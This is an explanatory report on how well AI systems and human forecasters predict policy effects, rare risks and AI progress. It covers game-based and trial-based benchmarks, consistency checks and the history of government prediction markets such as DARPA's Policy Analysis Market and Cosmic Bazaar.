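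FutureSearch says decision forecasts work when a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the background, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. Awarding a grant usually meets all four conditions, but passing a law rarely does, because many legislators have to agree, the process can take months, and a later parliament can repeal the law. FutureSearch acknowledges that its method doesn't fix the AI pause example. Decision forecasts are therefore better suited to a science ministry choosing among grant applications than to a cabinet considering a new law.

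FutureSearch offers no test of whether its causal forecasts are accurate. It relies on its record with ordinary questions and on its impression that the system reasons like a good human adviser. But skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to causal ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Alexander spoke to its experts. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the conditional ones. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They planned to publish a better test within months.

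### Tests in simulated worlds

A computer game gets around the problem that history happens only once, because it can be replayed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen between 30 and 210 turns later. To test causal forecasts, *ForecastBench-Sim* copies the saved game, changes one thing and lets the copy play on. It can then check the forecast against what happened in the altered game.

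Researchers tested two changes in a game, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. They compared the forecasts each of nine models made with and without information about the change. On average, the information brought every model's forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

That is a low bar, because a model could improve just by recognising that a civilisation with 500 more gold will have a larger treasury. A control test is also hard to interpret. Adding an "if" clause that changed nothing barely affected Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, which was 0.169 without the clause and 0.165 with it. When the clause described the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change rather than the wording,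 but it doesn't show that the model responded correctly, because 0.360 is much worse than the score for always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues describe the intervention tests as demonstrations rather than a full benchmark.

In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test on the same game, with 1,900 decision points in 475 worlds. They made 11 kinds of change, such as altering a civilisation's treasury, its attitudes to its neighbours or the frequency of disasters, and compared each altered game with an unaltered one restarted from the same point. They also made placebo changes, which should have had little or no effect.

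To score predictions about the size of an effect, they used

Capture = 1 − (total error in predicted effects) / (total size of actual effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities, a forecaster who predicts 4 scores 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. One who predicts 25 gets the direction right but scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, which is worse than predicting no effect.

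The table shows four of the 11 models. In each column, zero is the score of a simple baseline, which extends past trends, guesses the direction or predicts no effect.

| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effect | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
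| GPT-5.6 Sol with a game manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Ten of the 11 models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all 11 did worse at predicting their size than a forecaster who always predicts no effect. Their main mistake was overreacting. They changed their forecasts about as much for placebo changes as for real ones, and when they got the direction right, 17–35% of their predicted effects were more than twice the true size. GLM-5.3, the best model at ordinary forecasting, was among the weaker ones at predicting direction.

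Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a manual of the game's rules and of patterns from other worlds roughly doubled its score on direction and made its score on size positive, so some of the models' difficulty was specific to this game. A policymaker could similarly give an AI forecaster a detailed account of how a tax or benefit works, though nobody has shown that this would help as much with real policies.

Li, Yu and colleagues also had models advise an AI player on its plans. Compared with letting the player review its own plans, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the civilisation's score by 1.40 and 1.28 points. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi K3 was the best of the three at ordinary forecasting. The experiment covered only 36 worlds, but it suggests that governments shouldn't choose an AI adviser solely by its rank in a forecasting tournament.

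*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tested models using simulators of real systems. Each model was shown how an outcome responded to past changes, then had to forecast the response to another. Every model did well when the new change repeated values it had already seen and much worse when the change went beyond them. A finance ministry might therefore get a good forecast for raising a tax from 20% to 22% if it has made similar increases before, but a poor one for raising it to 60%.

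### Tests on real policies

Games are only a rough guide to how people respond to real policies. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published findings about policies such as health insurance and gun laws. When the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were right 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 94.3% and GPT-4.1 51.7%.

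Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on these questions from 72% to 93%. Falsely telling them that analysts agreed the policy had no effect lowered accuracy to 34%, about the same as guessing. Officials who include their department's view in the question may therefore just get that view back.

The models may have remembered some of the answers, because He deliberately chose prominent studies that were probably in their training data. He counters that the models did no better on the most-cited studies. But if all 40 are well known, citation counts may be a poor guide to which ones the models remember. The test shows that a model can often give the right answer about a well-studied policy, which is useful to an official who hasn't read the research. It doesn't show that a model can predict the effect of a new policy.

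*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines five rule changes to a fact-checking scheme on the Chinese social network Weibo, such as paying contributors. Forecasters predicted whether four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same. GPT-6 Astra was right 67% of the time, the other three models scored between 39% and 53%, and 12 human forecasters averaged 50%. When the models' judgments guided a simulation of daily activity, its results were barely correlated with actual activity (−0.10 to 0.16).

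The study by Fan and colleagues doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is better than people at causal forecasting. They judged the answers by comparing activity after each change with a projection of earlier trends, so anything else that happened at the time could have affected the result. All 40 questions came from the same five events, which took place before the model's training data ended.

### Tests on randomised trials

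*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. Vivalt gave models the detailed plans that economists often publish before running a trial and asked them to predict the results. The models couldn't search the web, and the findings of every study used came out after their training data ended. Nearly all of the studies assigned people or groups to the policy at random, so their results measure what the policy caused.

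Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, which puts different outcomes on a common scale. If test scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, an effect of 0.05 is 5 points. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053. Its average squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 from always predicting no effect. Predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035. In CivWorldBench, by contrast, the models had failed to beat the no-effect forecast. One likely reason for the difference is that the models' training data describes thousands of trials similar to Vivalt's, whereas CivWorldBench's altered games had few close precedents.

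The errors are still large compared with the effects. The root mean square is about 0.15 for the errors and 0.20 for the effects. However, the models' uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. For five of the six models, 75% to 83% of results fell inside ranges that should contain 80%, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors.

Vivalt didn't have human experts answer the same questions, so the study doesn't show whether AI is better than the advisers a ministry already has. The sample may also be unusually easy. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions but could use only 1,459 across all the models, because the rest had no result that matched closely enough or failed other checks. Studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast, so officials have a reason to describe a proposed policy in detail. Most importantly, researchers can run trials of cash grants or school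 programmes but not of sanctions or a change of government, so success on trials is weak evidence that AI can forecast the effects of policies that can't be tested this way.

Where a trial is possible, a forecast can help a government decide whether to run one. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where the AI's forecasts are most uncertain and a clear answer could change the decision. If every outcome in the forecast range is beneficial, a ministry might reasonably go ahead without a trial. If the range includes both a large benefit and serious harm, a trial is probably worth the delay.

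AI may be less reliable at designing the study. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to plan how to measure the effects of policies from 744 published studies. Governments can't assign most of these policies at random. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 and chose the same statistical method as the original researchers only 49.3% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a ministry should still have a statistician check the design before it collects data.

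## Distant, rare and unprecedented events

A government usually learns within months whether an ordinary forecast was right, but it may have to wait decades for the events that could do the most damage. Severe pandemics are so rare that forecasters have few past cases to learn from and almost none to be scored on. A forecast about 2050 won't resolve until the officials who relied on it have retired. Advanced AI has no close precedent, so it is unclear what base rate forecasters should use. AI forecasters drew roughly level with experts in live tests, but most of the questions resolve within months, so the results give officials little evidence about forecasts of distant, rare or unprecedented events.

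### Telling a 1% risk from a 3% risk

Suppose $2 billion of preparations would save $100 billion if a severe pandemic began next year. By the cost–loss rule, a health ministry should pay for the preparations if the probability of such a pandemic is above 2%. One forecaster says 1% and another says 3%, so the ministry needs to know which forecaster to believe.

Track records will rarely show whether a forecast of 1% or 3% is more accurate. Across 100 independent questions, the expected number of events is one if the true chance of each is 1%, and three if it is 3%. Luck can easily hide that difference. If the true chance is 3%, one event or none will still occur about 19% of the time, and if it is 1%, two or more will occur about 26% of the time.

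The Brier score barely penalises the error. If 3% is right, a forecaster who says 1% scores worse by only 0.0004 on average. By the standards used earlier to compare an AI with a human team, a test would need about 2,300 questions to detect that gap. A logarithmic score, which penalises confident misses more heavily, would cut this to about 1,650, but no scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. For coups, researchers can pool countries. Annual forecasts for 190 countries would add up to 2,300 in about 12 years, though the test would take longer because coups come in waves. Researchers cannot pool countries for global pandemics, because there is only one observation a year for the whole world.

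Short records also make forecasters who ignore a rare risk look better than they are. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, then in about 90% of ten-year periods, a forecaster who always says 0% will get a better Brier score than one who always says 1%.

The way an official asks for a small probability can affect the answer. A scaffold that never goes below 2% would turn the 1% forecast into 2%, the ministry's threshold. Asking for odds, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 300, discourages people from rounding to whole percentages. Forecasters can also break the event into steps. A forecaster might estimate a 20% chance that a new virus starts spreading between people, a 25% chance that containment then fails, and a 20% chance that the resulting pandemic is severe. Multiplying these gives 1%. Each step is easier to compare with past cases than the whole chain, but the errors multiply too.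 If all three estimates are too low by a factor of 1.44, the true answer is about 3%.

There is very little evidence on how well AI forecasters handle unlikely outcomes. De Neufville finds that they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of their strategy game in which a model estimated the level that a civilisation's treasury had a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest ranges, about half of the outcomes fell below it. This error is large, but it comes from a game and concerns 10% risks rather than 1% ones. In Vivalt's test on economic trials, the models' ranges were about right, so good calibration on familiar kinds of question may not carry over to distant or unfamiliar ones.

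### Forecasts many years ahead

Few forecasts made decades ago can be scored, which limits what we can learn from them about how far ahead people can predict. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that many were too vague to judge, and others concerned figures that nobody published or kept measuring. One forecast from 1980 was precise enough to score. It put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Population changes slowly, however, so this success is weak evidence that people can forecast wars or new technologies.

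The best evidence on long-range political forecasts comes from questions that Tetlock put to specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. They estimated the probability that various countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. They also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last outcomes became known in 2022. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy declined as forecasts looked further ahead, and it declined faster on topics where expertise had not helped even in the short run.

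Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A 25-year record can therefore depend heavily on one or two events that might have turned out differently.

To give forecasters a reasonable chance, the study used only slow-moving variables, where between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years. The samples were small, the forecasters were rushed, and the probability scale was flawed. The study refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but it doesn't show that anyone can foresee a sudden break with the past.

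A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, was partly designed to test whether short-term accuracy shows whose long-term forecasts to trust before the outcomes are known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so an official could not have used it to decide whether to believe the more worried forecasters or the calmer ones. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the current-trend rule either.

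Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests one reason why short-term forecasting skill might not transfer to long-term questions. People who forecast a few months ahead learn that things usually change more slowly than they expect. Assuming slower change improves their scores, but it could make their forecasts badly wrong over 20 years.

No comparable study exists for AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment, which would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to forecast them. Results from the available substitutes are discouraging. In Lee and colleagues' game, the models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, and the latter score is worse than always answering 50% would earn. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) gave models only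 the past values of a data series. Over short periods, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a rule that repeats the last seasonal pattern, but over longer periods its errors were 5–7% larger than the rule's.

### Checks that need no outcome

Evaluators can check whether forecasts for 2050 contradict each other without waiting for the outcomes. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" must add up to 100%. The probability that A and B both happen must equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2035 than by 2030. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) turned ten rules of this kind into automatic tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

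Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 50% chance that a treaty will be ratified and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't be. If it treated those figures as fair prices, someone could sell it a contract that pays $1 on ratification for 50 cents and one that pays $1 on failure for 60 cents. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit it guarantees to such a trader, in a market whose prices move as people trade. If *p* is the forecast for "yes" and *q* the forecast for "no",

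Violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Consistent forecasts of success and failure add up to 100% and give a violation of zero. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they give about 0.057. Their violation is larger because the contradiction matters more when one forecast implies an 11% chance of failure and the other a 1% chance.

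To test whether these checks indicate accuracy, Paleka and colleagues compared violations with Brier scores for about a dozen set-ups of older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters that contradicted themselves more were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
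| Conditional probabilities multiply correctly | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" stays within its possible range | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "Yes" and "no" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With so few forecasters, the −0.36 could easily be due to chance, and even the higher figures are imprecise. Part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be better at everything, but the models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so the conditional check appears to capture something beyond general ability. All the questions resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues have released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers will eventually be able to test whether the link holds over a longer period.

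Risks over different periods should fit together as well. If an event has the same independent chance *f* each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk of nuclear war is 1% every year, the risk over a century is 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common but mistaken shortcuts for calculating the long-run risk. Adding the annual risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. People generally underestimate how fast risks accumulate, so an official should ask for both the annual and long-run figures.

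A mismatch isn't always a mistake, however. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The risk in the first year is 1%, but the risk over a century is about 43%, half of the 87% that a 2% annual risk would produce. The two forecasts are consistent because a decade of peace would be a reason to think the annual risk is zero.

Passing these checks doesn't make a forecaster right. Someone who always says 50% passes the yes/no check but fails the multiplication check, because 50% of 50% is 25%. More seriously, two forecasters can both be consistent and still disagree, in which case at least one is wrong. For example, one might put the risk of some disaster at 1% a year and 22% over 25 years, while the other puts it at 3% and 53%.

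Vendors can also tune their systems for consistency. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain contradictions, the forecasts did better on checks for those contradictions but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Contradictions should still worry a buyer, but their absence is only weak evidence that a system forecasts well.

### Forecasts of AI progress

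AI progress has few useful precedents, and many forecasts of it have now resolved. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while subject experts gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Participants overestimated another new technology, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

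Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the following years, including Todd's own.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% solved (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
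| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters on the first two measures, but Todd's forecasts were still far too low. Todd reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

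Some forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were further off on a test of simple computer tasks, where the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, and they missed by 20 points on a hacking test. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that an earlier survey of 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones had got the overall pace about right.

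Forecasters were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for a range they were 90% confident would contain AI's performance in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them by mid-2026. Early that summer, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the other six before the end of the year. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

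On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* gives an AI-produced proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with Anthropic's AI over about six weeks. *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, reports that independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, which checks proofs, confirmed Alpöge's proof.

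In the ordinary sense of the words, the 5% event happened within months, but how a forecasting platform would score the forecast depends on the resolution criteria. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that the AI worked without human help and that a peer-reviewed journal has published the proof. The Riemann proof would fail the first condition, because Alpöge supplied the initial strategy. The Navier–Stokes proof would count only after a journal publishes it. A question about the prize would take longer to resolve, because the institute's rules require a further two years of scrutiny. Someone who scored the 5% forecast under such criteria at the end of 2026 could record it as a success, even though the event would have surprised a science ministry that had relied on the forecast.

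### One big miss or a misleading method

Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that forecasters may simply have been unlucky about AI. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. AI's abilities also tend to improve together, so a long list of misses may amount to a single one. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.8 with one another contain only about as much evidence as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent questions. On this view, forecasters should expect progress to return to a more normal pace.

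Others think the usual method of forecasting fails on AI. Good forecasters start from a base rate and adjust it slightly for the case at hand. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 26 years, or about 4% a year, so this method would have produced a forecast of roughly 5%. But that rate describes people working without capable AI. Mathematicians also had more specific information. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be solved next. This predicted the order of solutions rather than the date, but a forecaster who knew it had reason to go above 5%.

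Todd's explanation of the early errors fits this second view. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged what a steady trend looks like on a benchmark. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same trend would take it from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

The second explanation looks stronger. Forecasts were too low in 2022, in August 2025 and in summer 2026, when forecasters could already see how earlier forecasts had turned out. One surprise can explain many misses at the same time, but it does not explain well why forecasters repeated the error once they knew about the surprise. The Epoch AI results are a reason for caution, because they show that forecasters came close on some of the same benchmarks.

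The mistake was to look at how often something had happened instead of how fast the ability to do it was growing. Base rates in general may not be to blame, since a growth rate is also a kind of base rate, and trend extrapolation was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament. Expecting little change has so far worked well for outcomes such as employment, which depend on companies and workers as well as on AI itself. An official who doubled every AI-related forecast would make the forecasts of these outcomes worse.

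Rewording the question for an AI forecaster doesn't solve the problem either. Alexander asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute whether the AI could be told to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress. They said the AI then just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

### Planning without a reliable probability

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view of forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It points out that no forecasts of AGI have resolved, so nobody can check the forecasters' calibration. The estimates are also unstable. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years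 closer, to 2047, between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart. The later survey's median for the full automation of work, a closely related question, was 2116.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use such forecasts to organise scenarios rather than as numbers to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would be very serious. Governments should plan in the same way for several AI futures, including ones in which AGI arrives soon.

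Policymakers should also decide in advance what evidence would make them revise the plan. Suggested triggers include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Safety rules should depend on what AI can do, while help for displaced workers can depend on what happens in the labour market. If progress is fast, policymakers who review the evidence only once a year would notice these signals too late.

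This advice reduces the need for exact probabilities but doesn't remove it. A government can't afford to prepare fully for every plausible, serious scenario, so it still has to judge which ones to spend money on. But it can look for measures that make sense across the whole range of credible forecasts.

The health ministry choosing between forecasts of 1% and 3% could do this. Its $2 billion programme is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%. Suppose that $400 million of the programme, spent on monitoring and spare vaccine capacity, would prevent half of the $100 billion loss. That part is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.8% ($400 million divided by $50 billion), so it is worth buying whichever forecast is right. The ministry could delay the rest until a new virus starts spreading between people, except for anything it could not then complete in time, such as a vaccine factory that takes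 three years to build.

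## How officials respond to forecasts and to machine advice

The health ministry in that example asks for forecasts, understands them and uses them to set its budget. Real governments have often asked for forecasts without understanding or using them. Since 2001, American and British agencies have paid for several systems that pool people's forecasts, and nearly all have closed. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the closures, because the US intelligence community's prediction market was more accurate than the reports it was meant to improve.

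### A market cancelled in a day

In 2001 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding work on prediction markets. One project, the Policy Analysis Market, would have let the public bet on military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. Traders could also have bet on combinations, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. Hanson, a member of the team, describes the project in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

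An early trial failed because a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over a few days. The team then tried an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, so nobody has to wait for a partner. In laboratory experiments, six traders set 255 prices in five minutes, and this design was the most accurate of those compared.

On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project as betting on terrorism. Newspapers called it "grotesque" the next morning, and the government cancelled it later that day (Meirowitz and Tucker, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, 2004). Hanson says the charge was false and that nobody in Congress asked whether the team could drop the offending parts. Bets would have been limited to a few tens of dollars, so nobody could have made much money from an atrocity.

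However, the sample screen on the project's website gave some basis for the charge, since it included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. Hanson describes these as colourful examples, while *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government*, the senator's press release, lists them among the contracts the market planned to sell. The Senate had already voted to stop funding the office that ran the project, because of a separate surveillance programme. The market closed before public trading began, so the episode shows how fragile political support can be but provides no evidence of how well the market would have forecast.

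### Ten years on a classified network

The next American attempt was a prediction market that the intelligence community opened on its classified network in 2010, where participants bet points instead of money. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. But one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

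No office wanted long-term responsibility for the classified prediction market. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods rather than run finished ones, and funding ended in 2020. The public tournament that the Good Judgment Project won had even less effect on reporting. Its forecasts were more accurate than the classified market's, but none of the officials interviewed knew of any attempt to include that kind of forecast in a finished report.

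Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence, from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, and sorted their answers by the obstacles they implied.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

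Analysts had little incentive to use the prediction market. It gave junior and senior analysts' views equal weight, and it would have left a record of who had been wrong. One analyst had assumed that its users were bored and "did not have an actual job".

Another interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. Under the cost–loss rule, the difference matters to an official whose threshold for acting is 30%, but not to one who would act at 10% or only above 60%. The market's organisers could have looked for decisions with thresholds between 20% and 40%. Several interviewees thought that one senior champion would solve much of the problem, because analysts would start citing the forecasts if someone powerful asked to see them. FAS also lists winning over leaders as a difficulty in the earlier tournaments, since busy analysts needed a reason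 to take part.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers' main question was how to get new forecasting programmes past the research stage, so they had to infer obstacles from the remedies interviewees suggested. They counted an answer under a heading if any one of the three researchers thought it belonged there. They also found most of their interviewees through forecasting projects or academic contacts, which probably left out the officials least interested in forecasting.

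The 8% figure for transparency may be especially misleading. When Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted to know how the platform worked, and others asked who had taken part, how accurate the forecasts had been or what evidence supported them. One said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. An AI forecaster can give its reasoning with every answer, which Hindustan Times calls useful for persuading decision-makers, but it can't provide the office, budget or senior champion that the market lacked.

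Fifteen of the 25 interviewees would have required analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality, and that resentment would eventually end the tool's use.

### Cosmic Bazaar, FORPOL and RAND

Britain set up its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020 under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for analytical standards across British intelligence. Its questions included whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date and how far Covid rates would fall. Participants could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the platform's first year.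 Only about 200 took part regularly in any month.

By 2023 Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters and was comparing their answers with those of INFER (2023), an American platform, on identical questions about subjects such as biofuels and AI. Officials were still interested in crowd forecasting in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier of software for it. But Cosmic Bazaar has ended, according to Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, though its work may resume through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation. The published figures count forecasters and forecasts, but don't show whether the platform changed any assessment that a minister received.

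In the Czech project FORPOL, the Prague think tank Czech Priorities worked with 16 public institutions and ministerial departments, each of which chose its topics and helped write the questions. From October 2022 to March 2023, an average of 72 forecasters answered each of the 54 questions, and the institutions received 16 reports with probabilities and reasons. The project was planned as a temporary trial and paid for by a charitable fund.

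Czech Priorities' *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* says that a handful of partners acted on the reports. One use was in redesigning debt relief, in a country where about 6% of people have debts in arrears. Slovakia's finance ministry asked for the odds of extreme economic outcomes so it could check its own judgments. Other partners said they had used the forecasts, but the organisers had seen no evidence of it. Only about a quarter of the promising contacts stayed to the end.

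The organisers had less trouble finding curious officials than getting suitable questions. Nearly every institution wanted forecasts about the distant future, and the organisers had to push hard to get any questions that would resolve soon. Officials also disliked putting probabilities in one chapter of a document that had none elsewhere. The forecasts fitted best where an issue had its own discussion and its own paper, and officials particularly liked getting a few pages of explanation with the numbers.

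These are the organisers' own claims, but they are modest enough to be believable. Czech Priorities adds that large effects on policy are hard to trace to one piece of information, and that the traceable uses tend to be small. A government that demands proof of a large effect will therefore probably cancel such a programme even if it is useful.

RAND's public forecasting platform followed a similar course. According to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, it began as CSET-Foretell, became INFER and then passed to RAND. From 2024 to 2026, decision-makers supplied topics, and several thousand analysts, specialists and members of the public made forecasts on them. The Baltic question discussed earlier would have been broken into parts on this platform. The programme recorded participants' accuracy, bias and reasoning. Funding came from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, other donors and RAND's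 own research funds, some of which came from its defence contracts. RAND has since closed the platform and now advises researchers and officials on using forecasts, including those from commercial platforms.

Some programmes take their questions directly from officials. Ingber's guest Adam Siegel, whose company Cultivate Labs built the software for the American intelligence market, describes a Swedish site called Glimt, where citizens answer questions from Ukrainian officials. Siegel says the results go into some of Kyiv's intelligence analysis. This is a vendor's account, but the arrangement avoids one weakness of the American market because the people who ask the questions already want the answers.

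### AI forecasters in government so far

There is little public evidence of how governments use AI forecasters. The start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. An investor who sits on Mantic's board says in CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) that some government agencies have already integrated its AI, but the company wouldn't name its customers. Integrating it could mean testing the system on old questions, reading its forecasts as background or basing decisions on them, and these uses require very different amounts of trust.

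British officials have reasons both to use such systems and to hesitate. In *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues argue that analysts who refuse to use AI risk breaking their professional standards, which require them to cover the available information comprehensively. But they also find that AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work. An assessment that draws on an AI forecast therefore has to convey uncertainty about the AI as well as the event.

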